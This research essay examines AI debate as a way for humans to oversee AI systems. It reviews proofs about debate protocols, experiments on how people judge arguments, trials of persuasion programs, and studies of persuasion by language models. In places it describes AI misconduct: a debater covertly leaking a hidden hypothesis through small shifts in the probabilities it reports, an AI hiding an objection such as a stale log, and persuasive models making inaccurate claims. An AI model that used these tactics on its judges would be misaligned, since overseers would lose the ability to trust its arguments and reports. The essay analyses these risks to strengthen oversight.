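Suppose the rule is that a claim is true if most published papers on it are correct and support it. Alice says two thirds of the papers meet this test. If the claim is false, at most half do, so she must be wrong about at least a sixth of all the papers. If Bob checks one of the papers she counted, chosen at random, his chance of finding a bad one is at least (1/6) / (2/3) = 1/4. But if Alice says 50 papers out of 99 meet the test, a single error reverses the majority. Bob's chance of finding it with one check is 1/50, and to be certain he would have to check all 50. The sensitivity is 4 in the first case and 50 in the second.

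Over d levels, the chance of catching a lie is at least 1/ρᵈ, where ρ is the sensitivity. With a sensitivity of 4 and three levels, this minimum is 1 in 64, so about 190 repetitions would catch a lie with 95% probability. Exploring the whole tree, with 99 sub-claims at each step, would mean checking 99³ = 970,299 items. With a sensitivity of 50 and three levels, the minimum falls to 1 in 125,000.

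This guarantee holds for each question, and honesty is a dominant strategy for both debaters. Bob only needs to know how the conclusion depends on the sub-claims, not which of them are false.

The paper also proves that no protocol can do substantially better if the only way to learn about human judgement is to query it. When every step has a sensitivity of at least ρ and every line of argument ends in a different question, a protocol needs at least (1 − 2ε)ρᵈ queries to be right with probability 1 − ε. In the three-level example, 95% reliability takes at least 58 queries. The bound counts Bob's queries as well as the judge's, so it is consistent with doubly-efficient debate, where the judge makes very few queries but Bob may have to check everything. A protocol might still beat the bound if Bob could use knowledge he didn't get from queries, but nobody has shown how.

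### Whether training finds the winning strategy

A winning strategy is useful only if training finds it. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) models this training. In each round, the debaters receive a question, propose an answer, debate it and see the verdict. They don't know in advance how the judge decides, and they never see the true answer.

In one example, a question has two possible answers and the proposer has two possible opening arguments. After one opening, the judge always accepts the correct answer. After the other, the judge accepts whichever answer the responder's reply favours. If the responder always agrees with the proposer, a wrong answer can become permanent, and the expected number of mistakes over T rounds is at least T/4. If the responder always disagrees, the expected number is at most 1.5 for any T.

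The agreeable responder is optimal if the goal is to minimise worst-case losses, because in the worst case the responder loses every round whatever it does. Lechner and colleagues therefore propose judging responders only on the rounds they could have won. Even then, opposition isn't always best. In another of their examples, debaters who are optimal by this measure can get half the answers wrong, while cooperating debaters get at most one wrong.

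A judge's errors can cause disproportionately many mistakes by the debaters. Suppose cooperating debaters with a perfect judge make at most d mistakes before learning the right answers. For some classes of judge, k wrong verdicts can then force a number of mistakes proportional to k × d. In ordinary online learning, a learner who sees the true labels except for k wrong ones makes roughly k mistakes when k is large. The difference matters for AI debate because nobody expects human judges to be perfect.

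### Winning honestly while conveying something else

Even a debater who always defends the right answer with true statements can have another aim. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, give the example of a debate over whether a bridge is unsafe. The debater proves that it is, but selects evidence that hints at neglected maintenance, a matter the judge was not asked to decide. The verdict is correct, but the selection affects what else the judge learns, whereas in the earlier game between lawyers, selecting arguments could change the verdict itself.

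Holland and colleagues prove that doubly-efficient debate allows one debater, Alice, to reveal information about a hidden hypothesis through the probabilities she reports. Bob and the judge have to tolerate small errors in these probabilities, so she can shift every report up slightly if the hypothesis is true and down slightly if it is false. If the shift Δ is small enough, it barely affects her chance of winning. Over T rounds, the information that the transcript reveals about the hypothesis grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, until it reaches a substantial share of the maximum possible.

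With K = 1, their limit on Δ is 1/2,400, so Δ²T reaches 1 only after about 5.8 million rounds. The theorem is better evidence that this channel exists than that it would matter in a debate of ordinary length. Choosing between whole arguments could convey much more. In another of their examples, a search has many correct results, three quarters of them in one half of a list, so a single correct result picked at random identifies that half 75% of the time.

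The proposed remedy lets Bob also challenge a shift that persists over many rounds. An honest Alice still wins with probability at least 3/5, while an Alice whose shift is large enough to detect wins with probability at most 1/150. The judge has more to check, and the guarantee covers only this way of conveying information.

### What argument graphs and these proofs can offer each other

The proofs and the theory of argument graphs use different objects for similar purposes.

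| Proofs about AI debate | Formal argumentation |
|---|---|
| A sub-claim is part of the case for a claim | An attack is a reason against an argument |
| An aggregation rule turns answers to sub-claims into an answer to the claim | A semantics turns a graph of attacks into labels |
| A line of argument ends when the judge checks a sub-claim | A line of argument ends when nobody has a reply |
| The judge is an oracle | The judge is a person with beliefs, which may be wrong |

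On a tree, grounded semantics is an aggregation rule. To defend A, Alice claims that B and D are both defeated, and A stands only if both claims are true. An error in either claim is enough to overturn the verdict, so the sensitivity is 2. If the log is stale, Bob has an even chance of picking the claim about D. Alice then relies on E, and the judge checks the log, which is a step the argument graph does not include.

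Accepting an argument with ten attackers has a sensitivity of 10 because all ten must fail, while rejecting an argument has a sensitivity of 1 because one successful attacker is enough. In the earlier tree with ten replies to every statement and six levels, a random check therefore has a 1 in 1,000 chance of catching a lie, which matches the 1,000 lines in a full proof. The caution that makes grounded semantics attractive for oversight also makes its verdicts take more work to check. A majority rule takes less work to check, but it could approve a patch with one fatal bug.

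Argument graphs could let a debater attack a conclusion without finding the flaw in the argument for it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list the lack of an argument and counterargument structure as a limitation of prover-estimator debate. In the example of the number x, Bob cannot say which range contains a factor, but he can argue that x fails the Miller–Rabin test, and the judge can rerun the test. This refutes Alice's conclusion without examining her ten ranges. It works because there happens to be a short proof that x is not prime. If Bob had only a good reason to suspect that x is not prime, his argument and Alice's would attack each other, and grounded semantics would leave both undecided.

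The proofs define the right answer and describe how hard it is to find a flaw, which argument graphs do not. But except in feature debate, they define the right answer as whatever follows from the oracle's answers. If the reviewer would accept the stale log even after careful thought, A counts as correct, and an honest debater would defend it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens if the oracle is wrong about some questions. A dishonest debater who knew which questions these were could build arguments that depended on them.

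A model of the judge's beliefs could describe such errors in more detail than an oracle can. A reviewer who believes E to degree 0.4 would probably say "no" every time they were asked about it, while an oracle that answers "yes" 40% of the time would give a mixture of answers. The reviewer's answer may also depend on what the debaters said earlier, including statements unrelated to the log, whereas the oracle answers each question in isolation.

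## Experiments: do people accept the arguments that the theory accepts?

Suppose a reviewer hears all five arguments about the patch and still rejects A, which every standard semantics accepts. The reviewer may disagree with the semantics, for instance by distrusting any patch that has been criticized, even if the criticism was answered. Or the reviewer may disagree about the attacks. "The tests were never run" and "The log shows that they ran" contradict each other, so the reviewer may think that D and E attack each other and neither wins, rather than that E defeats D. Or the reviewer may know something that nobody said, such as that the log is stale. Researchers can't distinguish these explanations if they record only the verdict.

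### Belief after an answered objection

In *Behavioral Experiments for Assessing the Abstract Argumentation Semantics of Reinstatement*, Rahwan, Madakkatel and colleagues (2010) tested whether defending an argument restores belief in it. They approached 20 people in offices, shopping malls and open spaces in Dubai and gave each of them six short disputes, each in three stages. One dispute began with the claim that Alex's car will halt because its battery isn't working. The objection was that the battery is working, because it was changed today. The reply was that the garage was closed today, so the battery wasn't changed. After each stage, participants rated the claim from 1 (certainly false) to 7 (certainly true).

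The average rating was 5.9 for the claim alone, 4.0 after the objection and 5.2 after the reply, so the reply recovered 1.2 of the 1.9 points lost. Under Dung's semantics, the claim is equally acceptable alone and after the reply. The h-categorizer fits the ratings better, since its strengths of 1, 0.5 and 0.67 put the three stages in the same order as the ratings.

Part of the shortfall may come from weak replies. A separate group of 18 people rated the objections at 5.1 when they saw them without the replies and at 4.1, close to the midpoint of the scale, once they had seen the replies. Anyone who still half believes an objection has good reason not to fully accept the claim.

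Rahwan and colleagues offer another explanation: participants can think of many objections to an experimenter's claims but suspend their disbelief until one explicit objection prompts them to consider the others. Bezou Vrakatseli, Prakken and Janssen, in *New Experiments on Reinstatement and Gradual Acceptability of Arguments*, tested versions of this idea in three online experiments, each completed by about 100 people.

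- The first repeated the original design. Ratings again failed to recover fully, ending at 5.21 after starting at 5.61.
- The second presented all three arguments at once, so that no objection could come as a surprise. The average rating was 5.12, not reliably different from 5.21.
- The third began with general rules, such as that a battery works if someone changed it the same day. Knowing the possible objections in advance should have lowered confidence in the claim before anyone attacked it. Instead, ratings were higher both at the start and at the end, and the drop between them remained.

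So the incomplete recovery is real, but surprise doesn't seem to explain it. The order of presentation might, because the claim always came first. Or participants may have had a different argument graph in mind.

### Disagreement about which attacks exist

In the car example, the objection denies a premise of the claim. The experimenters counted this as a one-way attack, but the premise contradicts the objection just as much. In *Directionality of Attacks in Natural Language Argumentation*, Cramer and Guillaume studied how people read such conflicts. They showed 27 students pairs of arguments, recorded which arguments the students accepted, rejected or left undecided, and inferred the attacks from those judgments. They also asked 14 researchers in formal argumentation to mark the attacks directly.

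| How one argument challenges the other | Students: one-way, as intended | Students: mutual | Experts: one-way, as intended | Experts: mutual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It denies a premise | 16% | 69% | 42% | 52% |
| It cites more recent research | 56% | 38% | 36% | 57% |
| It says the source is untrustworthy | 77% | 4% | 65% | under 1% |
| It denies a general rule the other relies on | 81% | 4% | 86% | 14% |

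Most of the premise denials came from the disputes that Rahwan and colleagues had used. If both attacks in the car example are mutual, grounded semantics leaves all three arguments undecided, and preferred semantics accepts the claim in only one of two labellings. In that case, a final rating of 5.2 is higher than the theory would suggest, not lower. The same data could mean that people trust a defended claim too little or too much, depending on which attacks they perceived.

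Longer exchanges produce more disagreement. For *Empirical Evaluation of Abstract Argumentation*, Polberg and Hunter recruited 69 people online and collected 40 responses to each of two dialogues about flu vaccines. At each of five steps, participants said how much they agreed with each statement, why, and whether it was a reason for or against earlier ones. One dialogue opens with the claim that hospital staff do not need flu shots. The other speaker answers that staff are often exposed to the virus, so the shots would be good for them. Polberg and Hunter meant this as an attack, but only 18 of the 40 participants marked it as a reason against the claim, and another 18 marked it as a reason for it.

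They attribute this to initial confusion, since most participants later marked the answer as an attack. But no more than half of the participants recognised all the intended attacks at any step, and only 30% did at the last step, when there were six statements. Most could tell which statements were connected but had trouble saying how.

Participants also saw some statements as supporting others in ways that the attacks alone do not explain. For example, in the most common graph at the fourth step, the claim that the vaccine causes flu supports the same speaker's earlier point that a mask is enough protection. Polberg and Hunter conclude that models of dialogue need support as well as attack. They also recommend assigning probabilities to whole graphs, because a persuader can't assume that the listener sees the intended graph.

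### Which semantics predicts judgements best

When two incompatible replies answer the same objection, as with the two engineers who disagreed about the input check, preferred semantics accepts the original claim and grounded semantics leaves it undecided.

Rahwan and colleagues tested this pattern in a second study with 47 people. Participants saw an argument that Cody flies because Cody is a bird, with either one reply or two incompatible ones, that Cody is a rabbit and that Cody is a cat. Two incompatible replies restored belief in the original claim about as well as one, whether or not participants thought one reply was better than the other. This favours preferred semantics, although a study of this size could miss a modest difference.

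Cramer and Guillaume (2018), in *Empirical Cognitive Study on Abstract Argumentation Semantics*, repeated the test using arguments in which pilot participants had mostly understood the attacks as intended. They had 130 students judge arguments alone, discuss them in small groups and then give a final individual answer. When the arguments were about science or calculation and two incompatible replies answered an objection, preferred semantics correctly predicted almost every judgement on which it differed from grounded semantics.

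People may be too willing to reject an objection when it has two incompatible replies. The replies justify rejecting it if one of them must be true, but both may be false. Cody, for example, could be a bird rather than a rabbit or a cat. A debater facing such judges could gain by giving two bad replies that contradict each other.

The same study included a harder graph, in which three arguments attack each other in a circle and each also attacks an objection to a claim. Grounded and preferred semantics leave everything undecided, but CF2 semantics, which Baroni and others introduced in 2005, accepts the claim.

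1. Divide the graph into groups, so that within each group a chain of attacks leads from every argument to every other.
2. Start with the groups that no outside argument attacks. From each, choose a conflict-free set that cannot be enlarged.
3. Delete the arguments in later groups that the chosen ones attack, and treat what remains in the same way.

In a circle of three, each such set contains one argument, so CF2 returns three outcomes. Whichever argument is chosen defeats the objection, so the claim is accepted in all three. But the chosen argument doesn't defend itself against its attacker, so it isn't admissible in Dung's sense. Of the judgements on which the semantics differed, 56% matched CF2, 12% matched grounded and preferred semantics, and 32% matched neither. Only 25 students judged this graph, all with the same set of arguments.

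*Technical report of "Empirical Study on Human Evaluation of Complex Argumentation Frameworks"* (Cramer and Guillaume, 2019) describes a later, broader test that used twelve graphs of three to eight arguments each, 60 arguments in all. Sixty-one students imagined looking for treasure on an island where some of the inhabitants lie. In every attack, one islander accused another of being untrustworthy, which people usually read as a one-way attack. The students saw the graph beside the text and again discussed their answers in groups.

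CF2 predicted 75.5% of the final answers, grounded semantics 75.0%, and preferred semantics 68.4%. The score for grounded semantics is less impressive than it looks because it leaves 48 of the 60 arguments undecided, so a student who ticked "undecided" at any sign of doubt would match it almost perfectly.

Cramer and Guillaume found evidence of two strategies. They set aside 12 students who often broke rules common to all the semantics, such as rejecting any argument that has an accepted attacker. Of the other 49 students, 22 followed grounded semantics whenever their answers obeyed those rules. The remaining 27 departed from it at least once. CF2 correctly predicted 79.8% of their answers, compared with 73.7% for preferred and 73.1% for grounded semantics. Sorting students this way was bound to make grounded semantics look worse among the 27, but it gave CF2 no obvious advantage over preferred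 semantics.

The instructions also influenced the answers, because their worked examples taught the students to accept unattacked arguments and to mark two mutual attackers as undecided. The experiment therefore shows how people extend these rules to harder graphs, but it gives little evidence about whether people would follow the rules without being taught them.

CF2 did badly on a graph containing a circle of six arguments. Cramer and van der Torre (2019), in *SCF2*, designed a new semantics partly to fix this. They also required that deleting an argument defeated in every outcome never change the result, reasoning that nobody would raise such an argument in a debate. But the incomplete recovery suggests that a critic would have good reason to raise one.

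### Arguments that nobody stated

Cramer and Guillaume's 2018 study found an exception even in the simplest disputes, where all the semantics agree. Only 40% of students accepted a defended claim, based on a news report, that Donald Trump had shot a lion, and another 40% rejected it. The students probably judged the claim by what they knew of Trump and of news reports, although the instructions told them to accept an argument unless the other arguments gave reasons to reject it.

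Participants in the flu study likewise drew on personal knowledge that they did not always disclose. Polberg and Hunter also observed that new and correct information didn't necessarily change people's beliefs. Asking for reasons, as this study did, helps distinguish stubbornness from a good objection that someone hasn't stated.

The treasure island scenario removes this influence because nobody has background knowledge about invented islanders. This makes it a cleaner test of the semantics but a poorer model of oversight, because the reviewer's best protection against the stale log is knowledge from outside the debate.

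### Showing people the graph

If people lose track of which arguments attack which, drawing the attacks as a graph might help. Vesic, Yun and Teovanovic (2022), in *Graphical Representation Enhances Human Compliance with Principles for Graded Argumentation Semantics*, asked 98 master's students in Belgrade to rate the strength of arguments in 16 short disputes. 57 students saw the text and the graph, and 41 saw only the text. The percentages show how often their ratings followed principles that theorists have proposed for gradual semantics.

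| Principle | Text only | Text and graph |
|---|---|---|
| An unattacked argument is stronger than an attacked one | 47% | 73% |
| An unattacked argument has full strength | 39% | 57% |
| Disputes with the same graph get the same ratings, whatever their content | 25% | 64% |
| Adding unconnected arguments does not change the ranking | 73% | 89% |

People who comply more with the theory don't necessarily judge better. In one dispute, nothing attacked the argument that tennis should pay young players more, but a sensible person might still find it only fairly strong. The graph can help people who have lost track of the dispute, but it may also lead them to set aside sound doubts about the content of the arguments.

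*Human compliance with computational argumentation principles* (Teovanović, Vesic and Yun, 2026) partly replicated the benefit in a second study. The benefit did not extend to the new principles tested, including the principle that an argument recovers when it is defended. This is a serious gap for debate, where a judge has to give the proponent credit for a good reply. A short tutorial improved compliance with several principles, and people who weren't given a graph did better when they drew one themselves.

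### Semantics as norms

Defenders of the theory can reply that a semantics is a norm for which arguments people should accept, so evidence about which ones they do accept can't refute it. Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues point out that people are notoriously bad at reasoning about probabilities, but that this is no objection to probability theory. They give experiments the more modest role of checking that a norm uses concepts people find natural.

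The comparison is too favourable to argumentation semantics, because probability theory has independent support. A bookmaker can guarantee a profit from anyone whose betting odds violate it. Semantics rest much more on examples that theorists find convincing, and Rahwan and colleagues object that theorists' intuitions about these examples often conflict. If a specialist's intuition that a verdict is right counts in favour of a semantics, the opposite intuition of many other people should count against it. Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues themselves complain that, apart from experiments, the only defence they could find for preferring arguments with fewer attackers was that the principle is "natural".

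A well-founded norm could establish which verdict the judge in an AI debate should reach, but that would not be enough, because training rewards debaters for the verdict the judge actually reaches.

### When the verdict is a training signal

A critic rewarded for lowering the judge's confidence in a claim would gain by raising objections it knows the proponent can answer, as it would under the h-categorizer. One answered objection lowered the claim's average rating by 0.7 points in the original experiment and 0.4 in the replication. If each further one lowered it by as much, which neither study tested, three would bring the average below the midpoint in the original experiment and five would in the replication. Rewarding only the final verdict would weaken this incentive, because the average judge still believed the claim after one answered objection.

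Because the recovery is incomplete, Rahwan and colleagues advise that persuasive programs may do better not to reveal an objection, even one they can answer. The AI system in the patch debate already had a reason to hide the stale log. Training it on judges like these would also reward it for hiding objections it could answer.

The right response to a surprising verdict depends on its cause. If judges accept the graph but lose track of its consequences, software can compute the verdict from their opinions of the individual arguments. If they see different attacks from those in the graph, the same software would replace their reading of the debate with the graph-maker's, so designers would first have to ask judges about each attack. If a judge knows of an unstated objection, asking for it and letting the debaters respond would be better than overriding the verdict.

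In all these experiments, researchers wrote the arguments and usually tried to make the attacks clear. Debaters competing for a reward may obscure them, for instance by wording a reply so that it seems to defeat an objection it merely contradicts. If people misread a friendly exchange of six statements about flu, they will probably do worse with a long one designed to mislead them. The experiments also measured agreement with a theory, mostly in disputes with no fact to check, so they can't show whether people who depart from grounded semantics reach false conclusions more often than people who follow it.

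## Trials and debate records: predicting who will be persuaded

A persuader who can predict how a listener will respond to each argument can choose the ones most likely to work. *Strategic Argumentation Dialogues for Persuasion* (Hadoux, Hunter and Polberg, 2021) describes a program that tries to do this and reports a test of it on members of the public. The program combines an argument graph, degrees of belief and a search through possible dialogues.

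Programs of this kind grew partly out of work on health. Chalaguine, Hadoux and colleagues observe in *Domain Modelling in Computational Persuasion for Behaviour Change in Healthcare* (2018) that most software for changing habits relies on questionnaires, games, diaries and reminders, and seldom argues with the user. To argue well, a program has to know the user's objection. One student may refuse to give up smoking for fear of losing too much weight and another for fear of gaining it, and a reply to the first fear won't answer the second.

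Listeners also differ in what they care about. A fundraiser for a hospital could mention its cancer research or its equipment for deaf people. A professor may believe both claims equally but care more about research. Hadoux and colleagues therefore give their program a user model with two parts, the listener's beliefs and concerns.

### A program that plans its arguments

The topic was whether British universities should keep charging students £9,000 a year. Hadoux and colleagues wrote 146 arguments by hand, drawing on online forums and newspapers, and arranged them in two overlapping argument graphs, one for keeping the fees and one for abolishing them. The program always argued against the participant's own view.

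The information about listeners came from surveys of other people. For each argument, 80 people said how far they agreed with it, and at least 40 said which concerns it touched, such as student finances, fairness or the economy. Another 110 people ranked the concerns by importance and answered questions about their personality and circumstances. The program used their answers to guess which concerns a new participant would rank first.

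A dialogue went as follows.

1. The program stated its position on the fees.
2. The participant chose one or more objections from a menu, or said that none applied and that they agreed or disagreed with the position.
3. The program replied to the objections, and the participant could object to the replies.
4. They continued until the program had no more to say or the participant had no more objections to choose from.

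The program could not examine every possible dialogue, so it used Monte Carlo tree search, a method also used by programs that play Go. Before each reply, it simulated 1,000 ways the conversation might continue. It predicted the participant's objections from the survey answers, scored each simulated ending, and used the scores to steer later simulations towards promising replies. It then gave the reply with the best results. Choosing a reply usually took between half a second and five seconds.

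The score was the predicted final belief in the program's position multiplied by a measure of how well its arguments matched the participant's likely concerns, and it did not take truth into account.

To predict belief, the program used two formulas. If the listener believes at least one objection to an argument, belief in the argument falls to

attacked belief = initial belief × the product of (1 − initial belief in b) over all attackers b

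If the listener ends up believing none of the objections, it recovers to

final belief = attacked belief + (1 − attacked belief) × the product of (1 − final belief in b) over all attackers b

Hadoux and colleagues wanted recovery to be incomplete, as it was in Rahwan and colleagues' experiments, but these formulas don't ensure that. In their own example, a listener believes a claim to degree 0.8, an objection to 0.6 and a reply to 0.7. The objection lowers belief in the claim to 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, and the reply lowers belief in the objection to 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. Belief in the claim then recovers to 0.32 + 0.68 × 0.82, or about 0.88, which is above the original 0.8. Hadoux and colleagues get 0.71 because they let belief in the objection recover too, although their rule forbids this while the listener still believes the reply.

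The error matters more for a listener who starts out opposed, as every participant did. If the listener's initial belief in the claim is 0.2, the same exchange raises it to 0.83 under the stated rule and to 0.61 under the calculation in the example. Either way, the program predicts that one good reply will turn an opponent into a supporter.

### What the fees trial found

The tailored program talked to 126 people. Another 119 talked to a program that used the same graphs but chose its counterarguments at random. Participants rated their view of abolishing the fees before and after the dialogue, on a scale from −3 to 3.

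| | Tailored program | Random program |
|---|---|---|
| Mean movement towards the program's position | 0.162 | 0.139 |
| Participants who moved towards it | 65 | 58 |
| Participants who moved away from it | 52 | 44 |
| Participants who did not move | 9 | 17 |
| Dialogues in which the program left an objection unanswered | 2% | 19% |

Both movements are small, at under 3% of the scale's length. There was also no control group that skipped the persuasive dialogue, so it is unclear how much people would have moved just from answering the question twice.

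Beliefs changed significantly with the tailored program (p = 0.018) but not with the random one (p = 0.84), and Hadoux and colleagues concluded from this that tailoring works. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect. Each test compares a group's beliefs before and after the dialogue, but neither compares the two programs. One result can fall just inside the threshold for significance and another outside it even when the difference between them is negligible.

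The journal version, published in 2023, does include a direct comparison. It finds no significant difference between the two groups' beliefs after the dialogues (p = 0.99). That test is insensitive because it compares final positions, not how far each person moved. The published averages allow a better check. The mean size of the movements, ignoring direction, was 0.308 with the tailored program and 0.321 with the random one. These figures imply a standard error of at least 0.035 for the difference between the programs. The difference is 0.023, so chance could easily produce it.

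The before-and-after tests also appear to contain a mistake. The program urged some participants to support keeping the fees and others to support abolishing them, so successful persuasion moved the first group down the scale and the second group up. The reported statistics suggest that everyone was tested for downward movement. Among people urged towards abolition, the random program produced an average upward movement of 0.309, but the reported p-value is 0.94, where a test for upward movement would give 0.06. Pooling the two groups makes their movements partly cancel, and with the random program they cancel almost completely. The p-value of 0.84 is therefore poor evidence that random arguments had no effect.

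The best evidence for tailoring comes from the people urged to support keeping the fees, a group this problem doesn't affect. They moved by 0.146 on average with the tailored program (p = 0.004) and by 0.094 with the random one (p = 0.16), but the difference is at most about one and a half standard errors. Among those urged towards abolition, the random program did better.

Even a clear difference between the programs would not have shown that the user model caused it, because the random program left far more objections unanswered. An opponent who chose replies thoughtfully but knew nothing about the listener might have done as well as the tailored program. Hadoux and colleagues acknowledge that they would need to test beliefs and concerns separately to know what each contributes. They also cite their earlier study of 100 participants, in which choosing arguments by the listener's concerns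 did beat choosing them at random.

### Winning every exchange

In 104 dialogues with the tailored program and 77 with the random one, the program answered every objection and the participant never said they disagreed for a reason that was not on the menu. The program would win these dialogues under all of Dung's semantics, because every line of argument ended with an unanswered statement by the program.

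Most participants were not persuaded. Their beliefs moved by an average of 0.165 with the tailored program and 0.203 with the random one, and in both groups more than a third moved away from the position, even though it had just been defended against every objection they raised. Hadoux and colleagues conclude that choosing arguments by the graph's structure is not enough. They had expected something like this, and asked participants for their beliefs instead of computing a winner.

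The tailored program answered every objection in 83% of its dialogues and the random one in 65%, so the comparison leaves out different kinds of participants in each group. The random program's higher average therefore doesn't show that tailoring backfires. The graph may still matter, since people who talked to the random program moved by 0.203 when the dialogue was complete and only 0.022 when it was incomplete. Answering objections may have helped, or the people whose objections were easy to answer may have been easier to persuade.

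The menu also limited what participants could say. About 15% of those who talked to the tailored program and 18% of those who talked to the random one disagreed at some point for a reason the menu didn't offer. In the patch debate, a reviewer who knew the log was stale would be in this position if the menu contained only A to E. Other participants may have chosen the closest available objection without revealing their real one, and their dialogues would count as complete even though the program never addressed it.

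### Records of real debates

In online debates, people argue in their own words about subjects they chose, rather than picking arguments from a menu. There are also enough of these debates for researchers to look for features that predict who wins. *Exploring the Role of Argument Structure in Online Debate Persuasion* (Li, Durmus and Cardie, 2020) represents the text of a debate as a graph in which statements support one another, a relation that Dung's graphs leave out. It uses recurring patterns of support to help predict the winner.

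In 2018, Durmus and Cardie compared audience members' prior beliefs with the language of the debate as predictors of persuasion. Li and colleagues cite that work as showing that the audience's characteristics and beliefs matter, and they cite later work in which a debater's skill, estimated from past debates, also helped predict success. The role of the audience's beliefs fits the epistemic approach, in which two listeners can accept the same graph and reach different verdicts.

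But a feature that predicts winning may not cause it. Suppose half of all debaters are skilled and win 70% of their debates, while the rest win 30%, and that 80% of the skilled debaters but only 20% of the rest back each claim with several supporting statements. Debaters who use this structure will then win 62% of their debates, and those who don't will win 38%, even if the structure has no effect. Adjusting for debaters' past success would remove some of this bias, but debaters also choose their subjects and sides, and the stronger side may have more support available.

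Prior beliefs raise the same difficulty. Audience members who share a debater's politics may vote for that debater because the arguments fit their beliefs, because they like the debater, or because they already held the conclusion. Only the first is persuasion by argument. A record of votes can't separate these explanations unless it also includes each person's prior beliefs. Even then, the results may be biased because people choose which debates to read.

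Change My View, a forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it, comes closer to recording a change of mind. Tan and colleagues studied it in 2016, and Hadoux and colleagues cite their work as evidence that longer discussions may be less effective. Length could tire people out, or it could equally be that discussions with stubborn people last longer because nobody changes their mind and ends them. The journal version of the fees trial reports no significant association between a dialogue's length and the change in belief, though a trial of that size could easily miss one.

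An experimenter can remove part of this confounding by deciding who reads what. Lukin, Anand and colleagues (2017), in *Argument Strength is in the Eye of the Beholder*, measured people's personalities and prior beliefs, showed them factual or emotional exchanges taken from an online forum, and predicted how far their beliefs would change. Such an experiment can compare the effects of the two kinds of exchange, but it can't show that a personality trait causes two readers to respond differently, because experimenters can't assign personalities.

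### Language models as persuaders

Language models let researchers run the same kind of experiment with tens of thousands of people and without a menu. Salvi and colleagues examined an early question in a 2025 study of GPT-4, which was whether a model persuades better if it knows something about its listener. The largest test since then suggests that it does, but only slightly.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 people in the UK talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers tried three ways of tailoring the model to the listener, including telling it the listener's initial view and reasons. On average, tailoring added 0.43 percentage points to the persuasive effect, and no method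 added more than 1 point. In the fees trial, the tailored program's advantage of 0.023 equals about 0.4 points on the 0 to 100 scale. That trial was far too small to detect such a small effect, so it neither supports nor contradicts the later result.

Instructions made more difference. Models told to provide facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, against 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Telling models to use stories or appeal to the listener's moral values worked less well than telling them to inform. Across instructions, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

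Hackenburg and colleagues also built a counterpart to the fees program's user model, but without an argument graph. They trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each possible reply would change the listener's belief. At every turn, the persuader wrote at least 12 replies and the predictor chose one. This method looks only one reply ahead, whereas tree search simulates the rest of the dialogue. Choosing replies this way added 2.3 points to the persuasiveness of openly available models and about 0.6 points to that of the leading commercial models of the time.

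Choosing replies in this way also lowered the open models' share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. Other changes that increased persuasion reduced accuracy more.

| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing replies by predicted belief change (open models) | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |
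| Training open models to imitate persuasive conversations | no clear change | +4.9 points |
| Telling a large open model to make up information | no clear change | −2.5 points |

The last two rows cast some doubt on the idea that models must become less accurate to become more persuasive. Imitation made the models more accurate without making them less persuasive, and deliberate fabrication didn't make them more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues also found no sign that inaccurate claims persuade better than accurate ones once the total number of claims is taken into account. Inaccuracy looks more like a by-product of making many claims quickly than the cause of the persuasion. A developer could therefore hope to train a model that is both accurate and persuasive, but rewarding persuasion alone won't produce one, because false claims apparently persuade as well as true ones.

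More recent models persuade better than professional and competitive human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models released up to early 2026 with several groups of human persuaders in written conversations about British policy. The table gives each group's effect relative to a non-political chat.

| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
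|---|---|---|
| Online survey workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed for cash prizes. Afterwards, 43 of them practised against the AI and saw what it would have said in their place, but their 1-point improvement was not statistically significant.

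The AI models lost their lead when they had to write about 50 words at a time and wait about a minute and a half before each reply. Under these limits, they persuaded no better than the coached debaters and made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. The limits also gave readers more time to think of objections, so this experiment doesn't show whether making fewer claims caused the drop in persuasiveness. But across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%.

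Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Participants' feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. The second link that debate needs, between an argument's merit and the judge's belief in it, failed here.

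Among people Hackenburg and colleagues contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This decline is somewhat reassuring about elections but much less so about oversight, because a judge gives the verdict as soon as the debate ends.

In all of these conversations, the listener heard only one side. AI debate depends on an opponent pointing out false claims, so these trials are better evidence about consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for an answer and nobody argues against it. They do show how much work an opponent would have to do. With 37 claims in 15 minutes, an opponent who needed even one minute to refute each false claim could soon run out of time, and the judge would have to notice which refutations succeeded.

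### Predicting belief for the judge's benefit

A user model would help the AI system in the patch debate choose arguments that the reviewer will accept, whether or not they are sound. Giving the critic the same user model restores some balance, but both sides then compete by appealing to the reviewer's habits, and this competition favours the side that is right only if those habits do.

A persuader needs only to predict what the reviewer will believe, but an overseer must also compare that belief with the truth. Suppose a model predicts perfectly that the reviewer accepts 80% of good patches and 60% of bad ones. The team can separate these two rates only if someone has checked which past patches were good. If a new patch is equally likely to be good or bad, the reviewer's approval raises the chance that it is good from 50% to only 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.6), or 57%, so the team would know to ask for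 more evidence.

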